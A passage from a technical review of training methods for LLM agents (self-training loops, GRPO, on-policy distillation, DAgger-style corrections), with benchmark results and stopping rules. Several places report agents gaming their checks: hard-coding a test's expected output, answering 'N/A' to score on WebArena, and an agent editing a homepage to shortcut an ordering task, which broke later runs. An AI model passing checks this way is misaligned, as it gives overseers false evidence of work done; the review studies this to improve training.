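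On 45 tasks in the Chrome browser, the pass rate rose from 60.0% to 77.8% after one round of training, and neither of the two later rounds beat that. By the third round, the agent used 163 actions in total, compared with 243 for the base model. After one round, the pass rate fell from 53.3% to 43.3% in the code editor VS Code and from 44.4% to 42.2% in the spreadsheet program Calc. He and colleagues also describe a variant that trains only on the agent's own successes, but they give no separate score for it. The test tasks were the seed tasks that Claude had demonstrated for the first training set, so the Chrome result has the same weakness as the WebArena one.

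| Work | Check | Tasks | Rounds | Data from stronger sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues | Agent's own admissions, error messages | The same 812 each time | 2 | None |
| Pan and colleagues, free-form agent | Unit tests | 2,438 | 1 | 491 teacher trajectories |
| Pan and colleagues, fixed stages | Unit tests | The same 230 each time | 2, then negligible gains | None |
| Lauffer and colleagues | Unit tests, repetition filter | 2,308 (larger student) | 1 | 1,000 teacher trajectories (smaller student) |
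| Wang and colleagues | Environment's success signal | Three simulated environments | 1 or 2 | All the data from earlier stages |
| Zhou and colleagues | Language model as judge | Expanded from seed tasks | Several | New trajectories every round |
| He and colleagues | Claude as judge | New ones aimed at weaknesses | Up to 3 | Claude demonstrations every round |

The loops in all three favourable reports mixed in data from stronger sources. Among the loops without such data, the best result is nine tasks, from the 7-billion-parameter MoatlessTools student.

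### Learning from successes and failures in pairs

Filtering out failed attempts discards information the agent could learn from. ETO (exploration-based trajectory optimization), a 2024 method, keeps failures and pairs each one with a successful trajectory for the same task. The agent then trains with a preference loss, which raises the probability of the better trajectory relative to the worse one, and explores again. IPR (iterative step-level process refinement), also from 2024, builds smaller pairs from individual steps. It estimates a step's value by having an agent finish the task from that point many times, and creates a pair where the student's action leads to worse results than the expert's.

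Both methods usually take the better example in each pair from an expert, so they still need a teacher, though it doesn't have to act in the student's states. They also need tasks with known good solutions.

Wang and colleagues re-ran ETO and compared it with supervised fine-tuning on the same expert data:

| Success rate | Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuning | Llama 3.1 8B, ETO | Qwen2.5 7B, fine-tuning | Qwen2.5 7B, ETO |
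|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, unfamiliar tasks | 71.6% | 71.6% | 80.6% | 76.1% |
| ScienceWorld, unfamiliar tasks | 72.0% | 77.3% | 63.3% | 65.9% |
| WebShop | 88.0% | 90.0% | 94.5% | 94.0% |

ETO helped both models on ScienceWorld and was neutral or harmful on ALFWorld. In a separate ScienceWorld test, Wang and colleagues applied direct preference optimization (DPO), an ordinary preference loss, after their first stage of training, and success on unfamiliar tasks fell from 77.7% to 73.5%. They compare this with 85.2% for their own method, but that figure also includes a second stage of teacher-written tasks, which alone had reached 79.6%. The filtering loop's fair margin is therefore 5.5 points.

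### Passing the check without doing the work

An agent in a self-training loop learns from every attempt that passes the tests, including those that use shortcuts. In the date-parsing example, it might add a line that returns the expected output for the exact string in the test. The test passes, the attempt enters the training set, and the next agent is more likely to write such lines.

An agent can take a shortcut on 38 WebArena tasks by answering "N/A", which the benchmark scores as correct. Patel and colleagues happened to avoid this problem because their filter removed those answers. If they had filtered with the benchmark's own scoring, attempts that immediately answered "N/A" could have made up well over half of the passing attempts, and those are the shortest and easiest to imitate.

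Wang and colleagues' results suggest that their check for success was loose. Their final agent succeeded on 97.0% of WebShop tasks, but its average score was only 67.5 out of 100. If success required full marks, the average would be at least 97, so "success" must have included purchases that only partly matched the request. On ScienceWorld, the self-training stage raised success by 3.8 points on familiar tasks and 5.5 on unfamiliar ones, but raised the average score by only 1.1 and 1.2. The agent apparently improved more at reaching the end of a task than at completing every part of it. None of these cases shows an agent deliberately trying to fool its check.

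Zhou and colleagues instruct their judge to trust the screenshots over the agent's own claims, but a judge's errors matter more on harder tasks. For a later stage of training, they checked outcomes with a mixture of rules and a similar judge, which agreed with people 83% of the time. If a judge is right 83% of the time about both successes and failures, and the agent solves 30% of the tasks, 68% of the kept attempts are correct. If the agent solves 10%, that share falls to 35%. Adding harder tasks each round therefore lowers the quality of the data unless the check also improves.

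### Lost variety over many rounds

When a model trains repeatedly on its own output, it loses rare behaviour first and can end up repeating a few patterns, which researchers call model collapse. Checking each attempt accurately does not prevent this, because the check removes wrong attempts but does not select among the correct ones.

In the earlier example of two routes to the same fix, copying $n$ successes reduced the chance that two attempts take different routes to $1 - 1/n$ of its previous value, on average. If each round replaces the data with $n$ new successes, $r$ rounds multiply that chance by $(1-1/n)^r$ on average, which approaches zero as $r$ grows.

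Suppose the developer accumulates data instead, so that round $k$ trains on $kn$ successes with equal weight. The new successes are then only $1/k$ of the total, and chance moves the proportions much less. The variance of the change shrinks by $k^2$, so the factor for round $k$ is $1 - 1/(nk^2)$, and the remaining variety is

$$2q(1-q)\prod_{k=1}^{r}\left(1 - \frac{1}{nk^2}\right)$$

This product does not go to zero. With the 60–40 split and five successes per round:

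| Chance that two attempts differ | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 5 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each round replaces the data | 48% | 38% | 31% | 16% | 5% |
| Data accumulate | 48% | 38% | 36% | 35% | 34% |

With accumulation, almost all the loss of routes happens in the first round, so it helps to make that round large. Accumulation can't recover a route that no sample contained.

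Keeping old successes also slows improvement, because they came from a weaker policy. In the earlier example of good and poor edits, an equal mix of old successes (60% good edits) and new ones (90%) would train the agent towards 75% good edits. A developer can limit this slowdown by dropping an old success once the current agent has solved the same task in the same way.

Fresh tasks can bring back routes that were lost by chance from the old ones, and they give the agent new problems instead of more copies of fixes it already knows. They are useful only if they can be run in a real environment and scored by a check, which was not possible with Patel and colleagues' imaginary websites.

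### When to stop

Repeated rounds have no natural end, since the check's pass rate can keep rising after real performance has peaked. Each of these rules relies on a different measurement:

- **Success on tasks outside the loop.** Run the old and new agents on the same held-out tasks and count the tasks gained, $g$, and lost, $l$. Stop if $g - l$ is below about $2\sqrt{g+l}$. With 30 gained and 20 lost, the difference of 10 is below 14, so the round has not shown an improvement.
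- **Accuracy of the kept attempts.** Have a person, or a slower and stricter check, inspect about 100 of them each round. If the correct share falls by more than about 15 points, which is twice the standard error of the difference near 50%, repair the check before training again.
- **Tasks solved at least once in $N$ attempts.** If this number stops rising, the agent is only rehearsing what it can do, and it needs new tasks or a teacher's corrections. If success on a single attempt has nearly caught up with it, the current tasks have little left to teach.
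- **Repetition and variety.** Track the share of attempts that repeat an action three times in a row, and how often two successes on one task edit different files. If loops increase or variety drops while held-out success is flat, return to the previous checkpoint and accumulate data.
- **The best round so far.** Keep the checkpoint with the highest held-out score instead of the latest. For both the WebArena and the Chrome agents, that was the first round. Then test it once on a third set of tasks, because the highest of several noisy scores is usually too high.

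## Collecting continuously with reinforcement learning or on-policy distillation

As collection rounds get smaller, they approach a limit where the agent trains once on each batch of its own rollouts and then collects the next. Reinforcement learning (RL) and on-policy distillation (OPD) both work at or near this limit. The training states come from the current agent or a recent version of it, so they don't go out of date the way a fixed dataset does. But the developer has to run the agent in its environment throughout training and needs some way to score its behavior.

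### The update rules

Most of the RL described here uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The agent attempts the same task several times, often eight, and a check gives attempt $k$ a reward $r_k$. The attempt's advantage measures how far that reward lies above or below the group's average $\bar r$, in units of the group's standard deviation $\sigma_r$:

$$A_k = \frac{r_k - \bar r}{\sigma_r}$$

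If two of eight attempts succeed, each success gets an advantage of 1.73 and each failure gets −0.58. Training raises or lowers the log-probability of every token in an attempt in proportion to that attempt's advantage. If all eight attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the agent learns nothing from the group.

Some developers make several updates on each batch. To keep the policy from running away from the data, GRPO multiplies the advantage by the ratio $\eta = \pi_\theta / \pi_{\text{old}}$, where $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy that collected the batch, and clips it:

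$$\min\big(\eta A,\; \mathrm{clip}(\eta,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\,A\big)$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, raising the probability of a token from a good attempt no longer increases the objective once that probability is 20% higher than it was at collection. On the first update, the ratio of the token's current probability to its probability at collection is 1, so the update is the same as the plain policy gradient.

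OPD replaces the reward with a comparison between two models. The student writes a token $y$ in context $c$, the teacher reads the same text, and the token's weight is

$$w = \log \pi_e(y \mid c) - \log \pi_\theta(y \mid c)$$

The on-policy distillation update comes from the reverse KL divergence. Its negative gradient is the average of $w\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ over the student's own tokens, where $w$ is the natural log of the teacher's probability divided by the student's, plus a term that vanishes because probabilities sum to 1. If the student gave a token 20% and the teacher gave it 60%, its weight is +1.10, and if the student gave it 50% and the teacher 2%, its weight is −3.22. The teacher generates no text, and the method doesn't need to check whether the attempt succeeded.

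### One mistake under four methods

In the common objective of Li and colleagues from the first section, each method is a choice of states, actions and weights. Their full version also allows a penalty for moving far from the previous policy. Suppose that in one attempt at the date-parsing task, the student searches correctly, opens `forms.py` instead of `dates.py`, and eventually fails. The student gave opening the wrong file a probability of 60%, the teacher gave it 4%, and two of the student's eight attempts succeeded.

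| Method | States | Actions | Weight | Effect of this attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | Teacher's | Teacher's | 1 | None, since the data do not contain it |
| DAgger | Mixture of both | Teacher's | 1 | Raises the probability of opening `dates.py` |
| OPD | Student's | Student's | $\log \pi_e - \log \pi_\theta$ | −2.71 on the wrong file name, near 0 on the search |
| RL | Student's | Student's | Advantage | −0.58 on everything, including the correct search |

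RL penalises the search as well as the mistake. Successful attempts contain the same search, so the wrongful penalty on it averages out, but only over many attempts. OPD identifies the mistake immediately and lowers the probability of `forms.py`, but it can reinforce `dates.py` only when the student samples it. Both methods are therefore slow to teach an action that the student almost never takes.

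### What fresh rollouts cost

Reinforcement learning needs no teacher, so it isn't limited by a teacher's ability, and it learns from the failures that rejection sampling discards. However, it needs many rollouts per update. On-policy distillation gets a training signal on every token, but it requires the teacher's token probabilities, which rules out most closed models as teachers.

A weak student makes poor use of either method at first. Li and colleagues compared OPD with their DAgger-style training on a 4-billion-parameter student. After about 3,000 training samples, the OPD student solved 13% of a fixed set of 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks, and the DAgger student solved 20%. DAgger's early trajectories come mostly from the teacher and reach useful states, while OPD's early training samples come from attempts that have already gone wrong.

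RL training on multi-turn tasks can also collapse. In *T²PO*, Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026) show runs in which the success rate fell while the size of the updates grew sharply. They attribute the collapse to agents that keep reasoning or acting without making progress, so their method cuts reasoning short once the model's uncertainty stops changing and regenerates turns that add too little.

Reusing rollouts would reduce the number that must be collected, but the evidence on reuse conflicts. Among the 74 RL runs on mathematics logged in *Unlocking the Critic* (2026), 23 of the 29 with more than one update per batch failed, compared with 8 of the 45 with a single update. The gap is large, but the runs also differed in other settings, so this isn't a controlled experiment.

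*How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) reports contrary evidence. Its experiment sampled eight answers to each mathematics problem once and trained only on those. Average accuracy over five benchmarks was 44.2% with small batches, which allowed 1,259 updates, and 41.9% with the largest batches, which allowed about 160. Occasional fresh rollouts still helped when the total number of updates was fixed.

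The two results are compatible if the number of updates is a poor measure of staleness, since a thousand small updates can change a policy less than eight large ones. Both results concern single answers to mathematics problems. An agent's old rollouts contain old states as well as old actions, so they probably become stale sooner.

Two methods from 2026 try to give RL a denser signal. *PivotOPD* adds teacher supervision to group-based RL, but only around mistakes that matter. It marks a turn as pivotal when the student's action differs from a known correct one, trains the student to avoid that mistake, and has the teacher name a recovery action at each of the next few turns. In 77.8% of failed ALFWorld attempts, at least one marked turn was within one turn of the true mistake, at least twice the rate for random turns. The method needs a known correct action for comparison, which open-ended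 coding tasks don't provide.

*Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* (2026) takes its training signal from the environment instead. The model writes several programs for a problem, the system runs them against public tests, and the execution logs serve as supervision. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, this beat GRPO by a large margin. GRPO can use only whether a program passes, not the error messages. The problems call for single programs, though, whereas a long agent trajectory already contains most of its error messages in its history.

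### Results on software repair

Li and colleagues trained the same two students with each method and tested them on 466 SWE-bench Verified tasks:

| Training method | 4-billion student | 8-billion student |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| GRPO | 11.6% | 8.2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on teacher trajectories | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| OPD | 23.4% | 26.2% |

On-policy distillation (OPD) solved about 2 more tasks than supervised fine-tuning with the smaller student and 13 more with the larger one. The standard error of each difference is nearly 3 percentage points, so the experiment doesn't establish that OPD is better. DAgger-style training beat OPD with both students, by 3.9 and 3.6 points.

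GRPO added only about two tasks to each student's total, but this is weak evidence about RL. The GRPO runs used only 293 training tasks, which earlier researchers had chosen for their moderate difficulty, while the other methods drew on 2,338. They made three passes with eight attempts per task, or about 7,000 rollouts in 28 batches, at a third of OPD's learning rate. They also started from the untrained models, and 7,000 pass-or-fail rewards provide little to learn from when a student fails nine times in ten. After GRPO the smaller student still submitted a patch in only 53% of attempts, compared with 98% after OPD. A published 8-billion-parameter agent trained with RL on the same 293 tasks scored 9.4%, so the failure isn't specific to this implementation.

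### Results at matched compute

Ye and colleagues measured how much RL a student needs to match their short teacher corrections. A 3-billion-parameter student trained on one demonstration per HotpotQA question scored about 46%. Adding one-turn corrections and retraining raised this to 50.4% and took 0.37 hours on an eight-GPU machine, including the teacher's fee converted into machine time. Starting from the same student, GRPO needed 1.67 hours to pass 50.4%, and a variant called Dr. GRPO needed 2.09, about 4.5 and 5.6 times as much. Each RL update used 2,048 fresh rollouts, while the corrections used 3,000 in total. After 0.37 hours, neither RL run had gained a full percentage point.

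The target in this test was low. The starting and corrected students both came from an earlier training pipeline. With better tuning, the starting recipe reached 52.1% and the corrected one 54.5%, which halves the gap that RL would have to close. The test also measures how long each method takes to reach a fixed score, not the score it would eventually reach.

In the OPD test, a 0.6-billion-parameter student learned ALFWorld from an 8-billion-parameter teacher:

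| | GPU-hours | Familiar rooms | Unfamiliar rooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting student | | 69.8% | 71.5% |
| Corrections of up to three turns | 0.67 | 82.7% | 77.2% |
| OPD, one epoch | 0.70 | 71.4% | 72.2% |
| OPD, best of 12 epochs | 9.9 | 73.0% | 72.9% |

Although GPU time differed 15-fold, all 12 epochs of OPD took only 2.1 times as many arithmetic operations as the corrections. The rest of the gap arose because the teacher and the trainer were mostly idle while the student produced each small batch, a problem that better software could fix.

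OPD's poor score is harder to discount, but its training settings were conservative. It made 96 updates at a learning rate of one millionth, while the supervised run made about 256 at a peak rate 50 times higher. Ye and colleagues also ran each method only once. OPD more than doubled the starting score of Li and colleagues' larger students, so it can work.

All these experiments use students of at most 8 billion parameters, and Ye and colleagues' runs took less than 20 GPU-hours each. They are good evidence for using corrections when a much stronger teacher is cheap to call, but little evidence about what suits a developer training one of the strongest models, who has no such teacher and can run far more rollouts. Task length could also change the ranking. A HotpotQA attempt lasts at most five turns, while a repair agent can take 100. Longer attempts take more compute to run, but their histories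 also take more compute for the teacher to read.

### Supervised fine-tuning first, then reinforcement learning

Developers commonly avoid the poor early rollouts by imitating a teacher first and switching to RL once the student succeeds often enough. In *How to Train Your LLM Web Agent*, Vattikonda, Ravichandran and colleagues (2025) studied when to switch. They first had an 8-billion-parameter Llama model imitate successful attempts by a 70-billion-parameter one, saved checkpoints along the way, and continued training from each with GRPO. They trained 1,370 configurations and estimated which settings matter by repeatedly resampling the runs and recording which setting performed best.

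The table gives success rates on new versions of the training tasks, with success rates on entirely new tasks in brackets. MiniWoB++ has short web tasks, and WorkArena has office tasks.

| | MiniWoB++ | WorkArena |
|---|---|---|
| Student before training | 29.5% (36.4%) | 8.3% (4.2%) |
| RL only | 43.5% (43.5%) | 8.0% (11.5%) |
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 55.2% (56.7%) | 28.4% (26.4%) |
| Supervised fine-tuning, then RL | 67.2% (63.3%) | 35.4% (28.8%) |
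| Teacher | 63.2% (61.9%) | 36.0% (44.0%) |

Switching early, but not immediately, worked best. On MiniWoB++, an early switch reached supervised fine-tuning's best score with about 6 exaFLOPs (billion billion operations) instead of 11, counting the teacher's discarded attempts.

Some imitation has to come first because an untrained student produces too many groups with no success. On WorkArena the untrained student succeeded 8.3% of the time, so if every task were equally hard, half of all groups of eight attempts would contain no success. At a 28.4% success rate, only 7% would. Supervised fine-tuning also makes the policy much less random, which Vattikonda and colleagues suggest is why the best RL settings change after it. This may also be a reason not to imitate for too long, because a less random policy explores less during RL. They offer no rule for choosing in advance when to switch.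 A developer could check how many groups contain both a success and a failure, and switch to RL once most do.

On WorkArena, RL helped much less with new tasks, and 14 of the 33 tasks remained unsolved. The teacher couldn't do some of them either, and the student never found a solution that RL could reinforce. The agents also found shortcuts. One agent that was asked to order hardware edited its homepage to add a direct link to the order form, and this passed the check. The edit persisted and broke later attempts by other agents.

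For a second student, Qwen 2.5 7B, the researchers replaced GRPO with training on successful trajectories from the current agent, which was more stable. This raised success on MiniWoB++ from 57.0% to 65.0%. The same kind of self-training had badly damaged 32-billion-parameter coding students when their developers ran it as a single large round, so small, frequent updates may be safer.

Ye and colleagues also report that, with this recipe, RL on 760 tasks raised the command-line benchmark score of the student that had imitated the whole corpus from 13.2% to 16.7%. The student trained with three-turn corrections and no RL scored higher, at 19.1%. These scores are noisy, and nobody has yet tried RL on the corrected student.

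### A few large batches

An agent that talks to customers can't practise on them thousands of times an hour, and a simulated customer may be a poor copy. Jiang, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Policy Optimization*, propose a schedule between a single pass and continuous collection:

1. Deploy the current agent and log a batch of conversations.
2. Label each of the agent's messages with the conversation's final reward, discounted by 0.9 for every turn still to come. For a deal worth 0.8 that closes on turn 5, the first message gets $0.9^4 \times 0.8 = 0.52$. If the same deal closes on turn 3, it gets 0.65.
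3. Train a model to predict this label from the history and the message. It estimates $Q^\pi$, the value of sending that message and then carrying on as the current agent would.
4. Run ordinary GRPO on single messages, with $Q^\pi$ as the reward. No conversation has to continue.
5. Deploy the improved agent and start again.

If the new policy's messages have at least as high an average $Q^\pi$ as the old policy's in every state, the new policy is guaranteed to be at least as good over whole conversations, which justifies step 4. The proof uses the same chain of mixed policies as Ross and colleagues' linear bound. Each policy in the chain uses the new policy for one more message than the previous one did, and by assumption none of these changes lowers performance.

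The proof requires an accurate $Q^\pi$, but the learned estimate is reliable only for messages like those the deployed agent sent. Optimising against it for too long leads the agent to send messages unlike those it was trained on, so each round has to end with a new deployment.

Jiang and colleagues tested four rounds of 400 conversations in six negotiation games, with Qwen-2.5-7B on both sides. The scores are discounted rewards on new scenarios:

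| Game | Before training | Imitating its own agreed deals | Best other method | Iterative Policy Optimization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selling second-hand goods | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Splitting a sum of money | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Dividing books, hats and balls | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Dividing camping supplies | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| Job offer | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.35 |
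| Project with several partners | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

The method did best in five of the six games, though only by a small margin in the first. The agent improved little by imitating its own successes, partly because any agreement counted as a success, however bad the terms. All the methods collected trajectories in the same four batches, so the experiment doesn't measure how much an agent loses by collecting in batches instead of continuously. The negotiating partner also never changed, whereas real customers might respond differently to a new style of selling.

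### How many collections are enough

Theorists study this question by fixing the total number of attempts, $n$, and letting the learner collect them in $K$ batches. *Sample-Efficiency in Multi-Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes the range from $K=1$, a single pass, to $K=n$, where the learner can change its policy after every attempt. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of limit on the learner. In one, it must fix its batches ahead of time and can look at the data only when each batch ends. In the other, it can watch the data arrive but can change its policy only a few times.

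In a hypothetical task with ten steps, each step has ten options, only one of them right, and the learner can see how far each failed attempt got. Among 100 random attempts, one on average gets past the second step. A learner that collects 100 attempts at a time therefore gains a little under two steps per batch and finishes after about six batches, or 600 attempts. If it collected all its attempts in a single batch, only one in ten billion would succeed.

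The number of batches here grows with the number of steps to discover. In the 2023 paper's formal result, the number of batches an efficient learner needs similarly depends on the dimension of the problem, so a second batch is not always enough.

An agent that has already imitated a good teacher gets most of the steps right from the start, which may be why the first round of corrections often brings most of the gain. If further rounds are worthwhile, doubling the batch size each time allows a lot of data to be collected with few policy changes. Ten batches starting at 100 attempts give 102,300 in total, and after the first batch, the acting policy has always had access to at least a third of the data collected so far. But nobody knows the relevant dimension of a language model, so developers can't yet use the theory to choose a value for $K$.

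### Refreshing the tasks as well

Even with fresh rollouts, an agent eventually stops learning from a fixed list of tasks. *CoEvolve* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) adds new tasks during GRPO training. The system flags an attempt when the agent fails a task it recently solved, when it succeeds on some attempts at a task and fails on others, or when the attempt contains a rare pattern of actions. A language model reads the flagged attempts, explores the same part of the environment, and writes a new task with a solution. The system runs the solution to check it before adding the task to the training set.

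They tested the method on AppWorld, where agents operate simulated phone apps, and on the multi-turn part of BFCL, a test of calling software functions:

| Student | Test | Before training | GRPO | GRPO with new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | AppWorld | 1.2% | 26.8% | 28.0% |
| | BFCL | 13.5% | 56.0% | 61.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | AppWorld | 16.7% | 28.6% | 35.7% |
| | BFCL | 26.5% | 58.0% | 63.0% |
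| Qwen3-30B | AppWorld | 31.6% | 48.8% | 54.8% |
| | BFCL | 43.5% | 64.0% | 67.0% |

GRPO alone produced most of the improvement, even for a student that began at 1.2%, although it had failed on software repair. The training tasks here came from the environment itself, and the scores run from 0 to 1, so partial credit may have given a weak student something to learn from.

New tasks added a further 1 to 7 points. For the 4-billion-parameter student, Yang and colleagues raised the AppWorld score from 28.6% to 30.4% with new tasks from random exploration, and to 35.7% by aiming the exploration at the agent's weaknesses. The check on new tasks is lenient because the system keeps a task whose solution fails as long as the environment returns some reward. Some of the new tasks may therefore never have been shown to be solvable.
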